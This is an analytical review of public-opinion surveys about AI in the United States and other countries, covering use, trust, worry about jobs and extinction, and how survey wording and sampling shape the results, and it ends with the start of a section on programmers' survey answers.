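Concern jumped by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 polls and has hardly moved since. Excitement halved over the five years. The jump in concern followed the release of ChatGPT, when many Americans were hearing about chatbots for the first time, but the question didn't cover people's reasons. The wording also changed. Roser notes that in 2021 Pew opened with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", with speech recognition as an example. That may sound less alarming than "AI" does now,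 so the direction of the change in attitudes is more certain than its size.

Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Some of the rise among young adults could be due to turnover, since people leave the group when they turn 30 and new 18-year-olds join. But only about a sixth of the group is replaced in two years. Turnover alone could explain the group's 16-point rise from 2024 to 2026 only if almost everyone who left was unconcerned and almost everyone who joined was concerned. It is much more likely that many young adults changed their minds.

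The political parties have also moved in different directions. According to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI in 2021 and 2023, but by 2025 the parties were level. In June 2026, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were mainly concerned, according to Roser. Republicans regained the presidency in January 2025, so some people may be reacting more to who oversees AI than to the technology.

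### Use and trust

AI use grew while concern stayed high. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49 percent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024. In 2024, Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which would include anyone who tried one once and gave up, so the change in wording probably didn't inflate the growth.

Three other organisations found increases of a similar size. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults. *AI Adoption Report* (2026), by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, covers three polls in 2025. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 adults.

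| Survey | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Uses AI chatbots | 33% (2024) | 49% (February 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | Has used AI to research a topic | 37% (April 2025) | 51% (March 2026) |
| NORC | Uses AI in personal life at least occasionally | 49% (April 2025) | 62% (November 2025) |
| Rutgers University | Has used at least one major AI tool | 50% (late 2024) | 72% (July 2026) |

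The Rutgers figure is the highest, partly because it counts anyone who has ever used one of several tools. The survey also used a nonprobability sample, which tends to overstate use. The figures for daily use are closer, at 24 percent in Pew's poll and 27 percent in the Rutgers one.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports an exception to the growth in AI use. The center interviewed about 1,300 adults early in 2026 and again in the summer, and 1,241 people took part both times. The share using AI almost every day fell from 22 to 16 percent, with a decline in every age group. One four-month decline doesn't outweigh the longer trends, but it is a reason not to assume that use always rises.

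Americans' trust in AI's answers did not grow as they used it more. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 22 percent of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. In March 2026 the figure was 21 percent, though use of AI for research had risen by 14 percentage points.

NORC found far more trust in November 2025, when 50 percent said they had "some" or "a lot" of trust in information from AI. Only 5 percent chose "a lot", so the public may have been just as cautious in both polls, with the gap coming from how the answers were worded. That caution may be reasonable, since someone who trusts AI "only some of the time" may be checking the answers that need checking.

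### Approval since 2023

Bentley University and Gallup ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "more harm" fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026.

Among adults under 30, the improvement was slight and lasted only a year. The share who saw more harm than good fell from 30 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2024, then rose to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. The 11-point rise from 2025 to 2026 was the largest in any age group. Pew asks how people feel about AI and Gallup asks about its effects, but both series show young adults turning against AI while older people's views improved or held steady for part of the period.

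Quinnipiac University also found that the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44 to 55 percent between April 2025 and March 2026. The share expecting more good fell 4 points, to 34 percent, and the share with no opinion fell 7 points. Much of the net change therefore came from undecided people forming an opinion rather than from optimists changing their minds.

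Views seem to have been steadier since then. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second report under almost the same title, put the figure for "more harm" at 53 percent in September. Annenberg's two waves are more informative because they surveyed mostly the same people. The share expecting a negative effect on the United States went from 42 to 39 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance, and the average person's answer barely changed. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent over the same four months, so the survey could detect a large shift.

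A single question can't establish how negative the public is. Roser compared five surveys from 2026, all with probability samples, and found more negative than positive answers in every one. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes the most recent of these, an Ipsos poll conducted in October.

| Survey | Question | Negative | Positive | Middle answer |
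|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Concerned or excited | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Bentley-Gallup, May | More harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Annenberg, June–July | Effect on the United States over 10 years | 39% | 18% | 35% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | 34% | Not offered |
| Ipsos, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | Not offered |

The direction is the same in every poll. In two of them, only 9 percent gave a positive answer, but about four in ten Americans call AI good for society when they have to choose.

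Americans agree more widely that AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll that the Associated Press and NORC conducted in September 2026 with a probability sample of 2,140 adults. In it, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly, 8 percent said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right. Among Democrats, 76 percent said too quickly, as did 54 percent of Republicans. Pew found in February that 63 percent of adults said "too quickly."

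People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want it to stop. When Quinnipiac University offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety.

One recent poll found noticeably more favourable views. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 46 percent viewed AI favourably and 45 percent unfavourably in early October, compared with 42 and 51 percent a month earlier. Navigator is not among Roser's five probability surveys, and without evidence that it picked its respondents at random, its result deserves less weight than theirs. The ten-point rise in net favourability within a month also needs confirmation from another poll. The rise followed a White House summit on AI, and Republicans' views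 changed more than those of the public as a whole.

Navigator's result may not contradict the others as much as it appears to. An Ipsos poll begun a few days after Navigator's found that 57 percent thought AI was bad for society. But when asked about AI's effect on them personally, 50 percent said good and 49 percent said bad, almost the same split as Navigator's. People with a "favourable" view of AI may be thinking of the chatbot on their phone rather than AI's effect on society.

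### What worries people

Pollsters usually give people a list of possible harms and ask how likely or worrying each one is. The answers show which fears are common, but not which ones make people disapprove of AI. In the Ipsos poll, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54 percent that economic inequality would increase.

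Job loss is the fear most likely to be driving opinion. McClain and Park note that it was already one of the main reasons for concern in 2021. The share of adults who think AI will reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. The rise was steepest among those under 30, from 61 to 73 percent, and this group's general concern also rose most. Gallup, which asks about the next 10 years, found an increase from 73 to 79 percent in one year. Growing pessimism about jobs is consistent with the rise in general concern, but neither poll can prove that one caused the other.

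In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70 percent of Americans expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30 percent of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. That 30 percent was up from 24 percent in 2023 and 21 percent in 2025, according to trend tables from Quinnipiac University (2026). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) gives a higher figure of 41 percent, but its question also covered reduced hours.

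Many people also distrust those in charge of AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 5 percent said the people and organisations leading AI development represent their interests, 47 percent said they do not, and 46 percent said they didn't know enough to say. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 64 percent said their interests were not represented. In September, 45 percent said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29 percent said "not so much". Gallup found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier but above the levels of 2023 and 2024.

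Answers about confidence in government can depend heavily on politics. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54 to 74 percent in Pew's polls, while among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61 percent. Rutgers found a similar shift in confidence in AI to act in the public interest, which fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans, leaving the overall figure almost unchanged. Different experiences with chatbots are unlikely to explain these changes.

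Yet Democrats and Republicans agree that people should stay in control of AI. About eight in ten adults in Labow's report, with similar shares in each party, wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Still, when Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents harming humanity on their own.

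The share of Americans who fear for human survival could be a fifth or nearly three-quarters, depending on how the question is worded. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters. YouGov (2026) asked members of its paid online panel about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

| Poll in 2026 | Answer | Share |
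|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC News, October | High risk that the growth of AI leads to human extinction | 33% |
| Jain, May–June | Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov, May–June | Agrees that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence | 22% |

The 73 percent figure measures concern, which is much weaker than belief that AI will kill everyone, because people can be concerned about a disaster they consider unlikely. Only 6 percent of the voters in Jain's survey ranked AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. The fear may be sincere but abstract, or some people may be agreeing with a dramatic statement without giving it much thought. In 2023, YouGov had already found that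 46 percent were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, and it reported an increase during 2025.

### Users and non-users

Frequent users of AI view it more favorably than non-users do. In NORC's November 2025 poll, 66 percent of daily users thought AI would make society better and 31 percent thought it would make society worse. Among people who never used it in their personal lives, the figures were 19 and 65 percent. Eighty percent of daily users had at least some trust in the information AI provides, compared with 20 percent of non-users.

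NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence. If new users became as trusting as existing ones, the growth in use between April and November 2025 should have raised overall trust by about 7 points, from 43 to 50 percent. NORC asked about trust only in November, so its data cannot show whether this happened. In Quinnipiac's polls, however, trust stayed flat from April 2025 to March 2026. Quinnipiac's question is stricter, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that trusting people took up AI first and more doubtful people followed, or that some existing users lost confidence.

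Annenberg's results show which opinions differ between AI users and non-users. Non-users had not used AI in the past month, light users had used it once or a few times, and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day.

| Expects a negative effect over 10 years on... | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
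| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Medical research (February–March) | 27% | 17% | 10% |

Heavy users were much more hopeful than non-users about AI in education and medicine, but just as likely to expect harm to jobs and privacy. People can learn from using a chatbot that it explains algebra well, but they learn little about what employers will do. More heavy users than non-users also expected a positive effect on jobs (16 percent against 7), because fewer of them were unsure. Heavy users were evenly divided on AI's effect on the country as a whole, with 29 percent positive and 29 percent negative.

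Young adults are the clearest example of people using AI without approving of it. In Pew's February poll, adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, and adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Distrust of AI's answers doesn't seem to explain this. In Quinnipiac's poll, 26 percent of the youngest generation trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time, compared with 21 percent of all adults. But 81 percent of that generation expected fewer job opportunities, the highest figure of any generation.

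By contrast, YouGov found that adults under 45 were more optimistic than older people about AI's effect on their own lives. The evidence from Pew and Gallup is stronger, because YouGov's age group is much wider and opt-in panels like its own are least reliable for young adults.

### Good for me, bad for society

Americans tend to be less pessimistic about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on society. In Pew's February poll, 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16 percent expected a positive one. When asked about the effect on themselves, 31 percent expected a negative effect and 23 percent a positive one.

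People who use chatbots report practical benefits. Thirty percent of all adults told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, and 5 percent said chatbots hurt it. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, around six in ten users say chatbots help their productivity. Twenty-eight percent of all adults said chatbots help keep them informed, and 21 percent said they help their creativity. But only 8 percent said chatbots help their happiness, and 6 percent said they help their relationships, while 7 percent said they hurt them.

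Part of the gap between personal and social expectations may be unrelated to AI. YouGov notes that on many topics, Americans view their own lives more favorably than other people's. The two expectations can also both be right. A freelance designer may finish work faster with AI and still expect it to lower pay across the trade. However, the gap does not appear in every poll. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or good in people's own day-to-day lives, and a majority still expected more harm.

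### Decisions people will not hand over

Opposition is strongest when AI would make a decision about somebody. Rutgers asked about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision in any of these without human supervision, and between 45 and 54 percent wanted it to have no role. More people would let it assist, including about a third in hiring and about a quarter in parole decisions.

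In a Quinnipiac poll, 80 percent of respondents said they would be unwilling to have a job in which an AI program directly supervised them and set their tasks and schedule. Fifty-one percent opposed the military using AI to select targets, and 36 percent supported it.

Accuracy alone may not overcome this reluctance. Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Three percent wanted to rely on the AI alone, 14 percent on a human alone, and 81 percent on both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, saw this as a sign of distrust. But Quinnipiac didn't tell people that adding a human would make the reading less accurate, and a patient could reasonably expect two readers to catch more errors than one. Some may also want a person who can explain the result or answer for a mistake. A better test would tell people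 that adding a human makes the result worse and ask whether they still want one.

### Does use amount to acceptance?

Use of AI grew even as approval of it fell, which suggests that use doesn't depend on general approval. In Pew's polls, chatbot use rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, while the share of adults who were concerned about AI stayed at about half. In Quinnipiac's polls, use of AI for research rose as expectations of harm grew. Frequent users are still more favourable than everyone else. One can also reasonably argue that what people do counts for more than what they tell pollsters, since people choose to use chatbots for everyday tasks, and millions who call AI harmful keep using it.

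Much of the use is also not fully voluntary. According to Rutgers, 44 percent of employed adults use AI for work and 31 percent say their job requires it, so most people who use AI at work may have little choice. Sixty percent of adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries that appear automatically at the top of search results. Even when people can refuse to use AI, one person's refusal will not save anyone's job or slow the companies down, so someone who opposes the spread of AI can still gain by using it.

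Many critics of AI also use it. Navigator found that 35 percent of those with an unfavourable view of AI report using it. In the Rutgers survey, 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50 percent of all adults. While use rose from 50 to 72 percent, the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 percent.

Annenberg's summer figures give a rough estimate of how many people accept AI in the stricter sense of using it regularly without objecting to it. Heavy users made up 34 percent of adults, and 71 percent of these users did not expect AI to have a negative effect on the country. That is about 24 percent of all adults, though some of them may object to AI on other grounds. Only about 10 percent of adults were heavy users who expected AI to benefit the country.

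## How attitudes differ between countries

Americans are unusually negative about AI, but how unusual depends on the survey. In September 2026, Pew Research Center and Gallup each published a survey of 37 countries within a week of each other. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that in Pew's survey, Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned. Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that in Gallup's survey, positive feelings were more common than negative ones in every country except the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Both results can be correct because the organisations asked different questions.

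### Gallup's survey of 37 countries

Gallup is working with Microsoft, which sells AI products, on a survey that will eventually cover 140 countries. Diego-Rosell (2026) reports in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that the first results show more optimism than concern overall, but also wide differences in use and trust and a lot of worry in Western countries.

According to Lau and Nugroho, interviewers introduce AI by naming common uses, such as writing text or creating images, and tools that people in each country are likely to know. They do this because a more abstract definition confused people in test interviews. Anyone who has never heard of AI skips the questions about use and attitudes. Everyone else answers separate yes-or-no questions about whether AI makes them feel happy, sad, worried and so on.

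One South African in the test interviews could have said yes to several of these. He was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, but uneasy about jobs in his country and afraid that AI would use its knowledge of people to kill them. People can report both positive and negative feelings, so a country can be among the most worried and still have more positive ones. Diego-Rosell told Gault for *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026) that the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all rank near the top for worry, yet none is among the three exceptions.

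Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West", and Diego-Rosell said that worry about AI appears to be uniquely Western. It is early to conclude that, because Gallup has published results from about a quarter of the planned countries, and Diego-Rosell had not yet seen any from Germany or France. Also, two of the three countries where negative feelings prevail are in the Middle East.

As in the United States, people were more hopeful about their own lives than about their country. Chalfant reports that among people who had heard of AI, majorities in 25 countries expected it to improve their daily lives, but majorities in only 18 expected it to be good for their country. Some of these may not be majorities of all adults. In the median country 81 percent had heard of AI, so a 60 percent majority of that group would be only 49 percent of adults.

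The survey's figure for daily use needs more caution. Gault reports a median of 43 percent, and Gallup told Gault that this counted employed people who used AI every day for work or personal reasons and unemployed people who used it every day. As a share of all adults, 43 percent is hard to believe. Pew puts daily use in the United States at 24 percent, and The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) gives Microsoft's estimate that only 27.5 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in developed countries used a generative AI tool at all in the first quarter of 2026. If the 43 percent leaves out people who had never heard of AI, it would be about 35 percent of adults, which is still high. It would fit the other figures better if it were a share of people who have used AI.

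### Why Gallup cannot say whether use builds trust

Gault reports that people who used AI more tended to trust it more and feel more positive about it. Gallup wrote that this relationship was strong and consistent enough to suggest that trust and adoption are connected. But Gallup questioned each person only once, so the survey cannot show whether trust came before or after use. Diego-Rosell called this the biggest unanswered question.

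Gallup also measured only whether people trust AI to give accurate information. Diego-Rosell pointed out that trust can also include whether people think AI is safe, fair and protective of their privacy. Some respondents had positive feelings about AI but did not trust its answers.

AI users can be more positive about AI than non-users in every country, even if countries with more users are less positive overall. Suppose 60 of every 100 people in a rich country use AI, and 50 percent of users and 20 percent of non-users feel positive about it. That makes 38 positive people. In a poorer country only 20 of every 100 people use it, but 80 percent of users and 50 percent of non-users feel positive, which makes 56. This may partly explain Gallup's findings, since Gault notes that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future.

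### Different questions and different samples

Other multi-country surveys help explain why Pew's and Gallup's results look so different. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) describes an earlier survey of 25 countries. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, covers 47 countries. The polling company Ipsos surveys 32 countries for its annual AI Monitor (Ipsos, 2026). It also interviewed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google (Ipsos, 2026).

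| Survey | Countries | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | 37 | Separate yes-or-no questions about feelings | More positive than negative feelings in 34 countries |
| Pew, 2026 | 37 | More concerned, more excited, or both equally | Median of 37% more concerned, 41% both equally |
| Pew, 2025 | 25 | The same question | Median of 34% more concerned, 42% both equally, 16% more excited |
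| Melbourne-KPMG, 2025 | 47 | Whether they trust AI systems | 39% in advanced economies, 57% in emerging ones |
| Ipsos AI Monitor, 2026 | 32 | Separate questions about excitement and nervousness | Among people under 35, 56% excited and 52% nervous |
| Google-Ipsos, 2025 | 21 | Excited or concerned, with no middle answer | AI users: 69% excited, 31% concerned |

Gallup's survey can count someone with mixed feelings on both sides, while Pew's counts them on neither. "Excited" is also a stronger word than "happy", so a person who enjoys using a chatbot could easily tell Gallup that AI makes them happy without being excited that it is spreading through daily life. Google's survey offered no middle answer. Among people who use AI a lot, 86 percent chose "excited", while 71 percent of non-users chose "concerned".

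Survey wording also affects what people seem to expect for workers. In Google's survey, 66 percent thought workers were likely to benefit from AI, 13 points more than in 2023. In Pew's 2026 survey, the median share expecting fewer jobs was 46 percent, and only 9 percent expected more. These beliefs are compatible if AI helps the people who keep their jobs. But Google sells AI, and quoting its result without Pew's would give a very favourable picture.

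Sampling matters most in poorer countries. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 2025, mostly by telephone or face to face, in samples designed to represent whole populations. The Melbourne-KPMG and Ipsos surveys recruit mainly online. Online recruitment leaves out few people in Sweden, but in a country where many are offline it leaves out much of the population and overrepresents educated people in cities. In the Pew survey, frequent internet users and people with more education were generally more enthusiastic about AI, according to the South African technology news site IT-Online. Online surveys therefore probably exaggerate both enthusiasm in poorer countries and the gap between them and rich ones.

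Sampling is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Pew found greater concern in rich countries without relying on online volunteers. TechSpot reports that in many middle-income countries, richer and better educated people were more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs, so an online sample there could overstate pessimism about jobs even while overstating general enthusiasm for AI.

The surveys also seem to disagree about trends. In 17 countries that the Melbourne researchers surveyed in 2022, just before ChatGPT, and again later, people had become less trusting and more worried. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) emphasises rising optimism. The share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products grew from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025, although the share who were nervous also rose, to 52 percent. Those figures come from Ipsos's annual survey, so the report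 doesn't independently confirm Ipsos's findings. Ipsos itself sees little change since a sudden shift between 2022 and 2023. Different starting dates explain most of the disagreement, since only the comparison with 2022 includes the shock of ChatGPT.

### Trust in the United Kingdom

Multi-country surveys usually have room for only a few questions about trust. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 British adults in December 2025 how much they trusted information from AI chatbots and five other sources. Each person answered for two randomly chosen topics out of six, so each topic had about 670 respondents.

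| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 71% | 24% |
| Climate change | 70% | 24% |
| Legal matters | 69% | 19% |
| Health | 67% | 18% |
| Elections | 63% | 16% |
| Personal relationships | 38% | 10% |

People trusted chatbots more than newspapers, television or social media on every topic, but less than experts or online search. They also trusted friends and family more than chatbots, except on climate change. Most of those who trusted chatbots did so only "somewhat", which doesn't show whether they would act on a chatbot's legal advice without checking it.

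Weekly users were much more trusting of chatbots than less frequent users. Enock and Margetts describe them as 3.3 to 4.5 times more likely to trust chatbots, but these numbers are odds ratios, which make the difference sound larger than it is. For example, if 50 percent of less frequent users trusted chatbots, an odds ratio of 4 would mean that 80 percent of weekly users did, which is 1.6 times the share. Older people were slightly more trusting on health, law and elections than younger people who used chatbots equally often and were similar in other respects.

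Views of AI's overall effects were mixed. Seventy-seven percent of respondents were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70 percent were worried about the risks, so many must have been both. The average rating was 56.7 on a scale from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms), which looks mildly favourable.

That mild approval may come entirely from who took part. The participants were volunteers on Prolific, a website that pays people to complete studies. They matched the British population in age, gender and region, but 59 percent had a degree and 93 percent had used a chatbot. Enock and Margetts cite a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC in which only 58 percent had used one. About 68 percent of the Prolific sample used chatbots at least weekly, compared with 35 percent in the BBC study, and weekly users scored about 19 points higher on the scale than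 others. If weekly users had made up only 35 percent of the sample, the average would have been about 6 points lower, almost exactly at the middle of the scale. This correction is rough because Prolific volunteers may differ from the public in other ways too, but it would make the result more consistent with Britain's high rank for worry in Gallup's survey.

### Kinds of trust in China

In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) investigated what people mean when they say they trust AI. They began with 14 statements about competence, helpful intentions, honesty, emotional responsiveness and openness to checking. They tested these on 127 people, then refined the wording using 68 interviews of about ten minutes each with students and teachers at a high school.

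In December 2025, 934 people rated how far they agreed with the statements. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for statements that people tend to rate alike. They found a pattern in the answers of 455 people and tested it on the other 479. Ten statements remained, in three groups:

- Instrumental trust is confidence that AI is capable and useful for a task.
- Relational trust is a sense that AI responds attentively and appropriately to the person using it.
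- Transparency-grounded trust depends on explanations, sources that people can trace, and chances to check the answers.

The three tend to rise together but are not the same. A student who finds a chatbot patient and understanding may have high relational trust in it while doubting its chemistry answers. An engineer may trust its code but find its sympathy absurd, and the two could still have the same total score. Gallup's question about accurate information would probably not measure most of what the student values.

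Overall trust was higher among people who knew more about AI, used it more often and used it for more purposes, as in Britain and the United States. In the interviews, people also raised privacy, copyright, who is accountable when something goes wrong, and how much is at stake in a task. Lai and colleagues treat these as conditions that surround trust rather than parts of it.

They also analysed 595,403 posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, from January 2023 to September 2024. Over that time people wrote less about work and productivity and more about education and emotional interaction with AI. After adjusting for changes in topics and in who was posting, the researchers found no systematic shift toward praise or criticism. But posts overrepresent people who like to post, and censorship may remove some criticism.

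The study is better evidence of how trust in AI is structured than of how much Chinese people trust it. Respondents came from a survey service run by the technology company Tencent, had an average age of 29, and were mostly graduates. The study has no comparison group abroad, so it can't show that Chinese people trust AI for different reasons from Americans. Still, Lai and colleagues cite nationally representative research that describes "vigilant trust" in China, meaning high expectations of AI alongside a steady awareness of its risks. This attitude is more cautious than China's place among the most optimistic countries in Stanford's report might suggest.

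### Explanations for the divide

Most of the disagreement about AI is between people in the same country. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries to questions about job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in answers. Even this small share allows for large gaps between national averages. If 60 percent of people are worried in a typical country, a 6 percent share implies, on the standard formula, that about a third of countries would fall below 49 percent or above 70. In the survey, the share worried about jobs ranged from 43 percent in Finland to 82 percent in the Philippines. Interviews took place between late 2022 and early 2026, so some of the gaps could reflect when each country took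 part.

Income is the most obvious explanation for the differences between countries. Lippert (2026) notes in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. People there may think they have more to lose, while people in growing economies may expect AI to add to the growth. In a survey of 15 countries by the research company Public First, described in GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, Nigeria was the most positive and the United States and Canada were the most negative, which fits this explanation.

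But there are many exceptions. Singapore is rich and among the most optimistic countries in Stanford's report, and negative feelings prevail in Egypt, which is much poorer. In the data from Bautista and colleagues, the Philippines had the highest concern on all three questions, while Finland was among the least concerned about jobs.

Part of the gap also comes from people in poorer countries who have not formed an opinion. In Pew's 2026 survey, a median of 25 percent weren't sure what AI would do to jobs. Nigerians were almost evenly split between expecting fewer jobs (26 percent) and more (27 percent), and people in Thailand and the Philippines were especially likely to be unsure. Filipinos may be worried partly because they don't know what to expect. If people who are unsure form opinions the way Americans recently have, concern could rise in poorer countries even if no optimists change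 their minds.

In some countries where attitudes toward AI are especially positive or negative, trust in government is correspondingly high or low. IT-Online reports that 89 percent of Indians, 74 percent of Indonesians and 72 percent of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI in Pew's 2025 survey, compared with 22 percent of Greeks. Israel was one of the few places where excitement outweighed concern, and Greeks are among the most worried about jobs. This comparison covers too few countries to establish a cause, and people who are generally trusting may give favourable answers to both questions. The American evidence is somewhat stronger, because Democrats lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI as they became more concerned about AI than Republicans.

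Distrust of companies may also matter. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) ranks AI as the tenth most distrusted of the 198 brand categories that the polling company Morning Consult tracks. The distrust is concentrated in rich English-speaking countries, while trust has been rising elsewhere. Income alone would not explain why English-speaking countries stand out.

Job exposure is a more specific version of the income explanation. Chatbots write, translate and program, and more people in rich countries do such work for a living. In Pew's survey, 76 percent of South Koreans and Australians and 71 percent of Americans expected fewer jobs, compared with the median of 46 percent. Exposure might also explain some of the worry in the Philippines, which has a large call-centre industry. But it can't explain why Filipinos are also the least comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery.

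Gault suggests that news coverage has frightened Americans, who have heard company insiders warn that AI could end all life on Earth. Recent warnings may have added to the concern, but half of Americans were already mainly concerned in 2023. Pew found that people who had heard a lot about AI were more worried about its effect on jobs, but these people are also likely to be more educated and to work in offices. None of these surveys measured what news people had seen.

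Diego-Rosell suggested that general mood might explain attitudes in Egypt and Palestine, since people who live with a lot of stress may feel worse about everything, including AI. Gallup could test this because it also asks people about their own worry and stress in its World Poll. The explanation works less well for the Netherlands, New Zealand and Ireland, which usually score high in life satisfaction surveys but rank near the top for worry about AI.

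Cultural values are the hardest explanation to test, because almost any difference between countries can be attributed to them after the fact. Japan and South Korea are more comfortable than most countries with driverless cars and robotic surgery, which could reflect a friendlier attitude toward robots. But South Koreans are among the most pessimistic about jobs. According to Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*, South Korea and Israel were the only countries in Pew's 2025 survey where concern did not outweigh excitement. A year later, Israel was the only country where excitement outweighed concern, and South Korea's values are unlikely to have changed much in that time.

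## Surveys of programmers, doctors, scientists and AI researchers

Most people polled about AI cannot check its answers about software or medicine, but programmers and doctors often can. If trust depended mainly on the quality of the answers, these professionals' opinions should be better informed than the public's.

### Programmers

The best-known figures on programmers come from Stack Overflow, a website where they answer each other's technical questions. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44 percent of respondents to the site's annual survey used AI tools in 2023, 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. Meanwhile, their opinion of the tools seemed to get worse. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reports that 46 percent distrusted the accuracy of AI's output, up from 31 percent a year earlier.

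| Survey answer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI tools | 62% | 79% | 83% (new wording) |
| Has a favourable view of using them | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Trusts their accuracy | 43% | 33% | Not asked |
| Distrusts their accuracy | 31% | 46% | Not asked |

In the full results from Stack Overflow (2025), 3.1 percent of respondents "highly" trusted AI's accuracy and 29.6 percent "somewhat" trusted it. Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) gives 2.7 and 40.3 percent for the year before. Some reports say that 29 percent trusted AI in 2025, a figure from Stack Overflow's blog post *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which describes a fall from 40 percent to 29. For both years, the post seems to have left out the few respondents with high trust.

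A more serious problem with both versions is that the trust figures for the two years seem to cover different groups. In 2024 about 37,600 people said they used AI tools, and 37,302 people answered the question on trust, so Stack Overflow seems to have asked only users. In 2025, 33,662 people answered the question on use and 33,244 answered the one on trust, so nearly all the non-users must have answered it too. People who avoid AI are probably less inclined to trust it, so including them would lower the average even if no user had changed their mind.

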